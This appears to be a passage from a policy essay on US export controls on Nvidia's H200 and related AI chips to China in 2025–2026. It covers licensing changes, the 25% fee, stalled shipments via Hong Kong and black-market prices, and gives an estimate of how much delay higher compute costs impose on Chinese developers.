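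In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a 25% fee. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP, and it was far from obsolete. According to the Institute for Progress, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters that month mainly used chips of the H200's generation. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* reports that the announcement came as the Justice Department revealed it had broken up a $160 million operation to smuggle H100s and H200s into China.

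In January 2026, BIS formally replaced its presumption that it would refuse H200 licences with a review of each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions, which include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. Chips entering the country on their way to China faced a 25% tariff, through which the government would collect its share. It may have chosen an import duty because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

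Nvidia's H200 chips were slow to reach China. In February Nvidia had a licence to export small amounts but had earned no revenue from them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. In March Beijing reportedly approved imports, while Washington considered a cap of 75,000 chips for each Chinese customer (PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress of only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

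Sales, including those of other licensed chips of the same generation, then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. At the reported price of $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, so either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales or the count is too high.

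The controls on both chips bound Nvidia, but the administration could change them without a vote in Congress, and did so twice in a year. A law prohibiting specific sales would be harder to undo because Congress would have to repeal it. If the law only told BIS to license chips, the administration could still approve almost any sale.

### Raising costs and buying time

Defenders of export controls can accept most of this evidence and still argue that the controls work by making computing power more expensive and slower to obtain, even if they don't stop every chip. At the highest November price, a Chinese company with $340 million could buy 100 B300 servers on the black market, compared with about 570 at the price abroad. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that even servers with five-year-old A100 chips tripled in price, to as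 much as $82,000.

The earlier efficiency estimates can turn a higher cost into a delay. If compute becomes m times as expensive, and the amount needed falls r-fold each year, a developer with a fixed budget falls behind by

ln(m) ÷ ln(r) years

With m = 5 and r = 3, the delay is about a year and a half. The delay is probably shorter for China as a whole, because its developers also use domestic chips, earlier legal purchases and rented computing power, none of which cost five times the foreign price. A larger budget would also shorten the delay.

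A delay also gives Chinese chip designers time to catch up. Defenders answer that controls on chip-making equipment and memory slow those designers too, and Epoch AI identifies equipment restrictions as a constraint on Chinese production. The controls therefore depend on one another, because restricting finished chips while selling the machines to make them would mostly help Huawei.

The value of the delay depends on how a government uses it. Eighteen months might be enough to set up customer checks at every large cloud company or to require location tracking on new chips. But going by Petrie and Aarne's estimates, putting tamper-resistant controls into most of the chips used for advanced AI would take 3.7 to 7.9 years. A government that wanted to maintain the delay until then would have to keep lowering its thresholds and catching smugglers, probably under more than one president.
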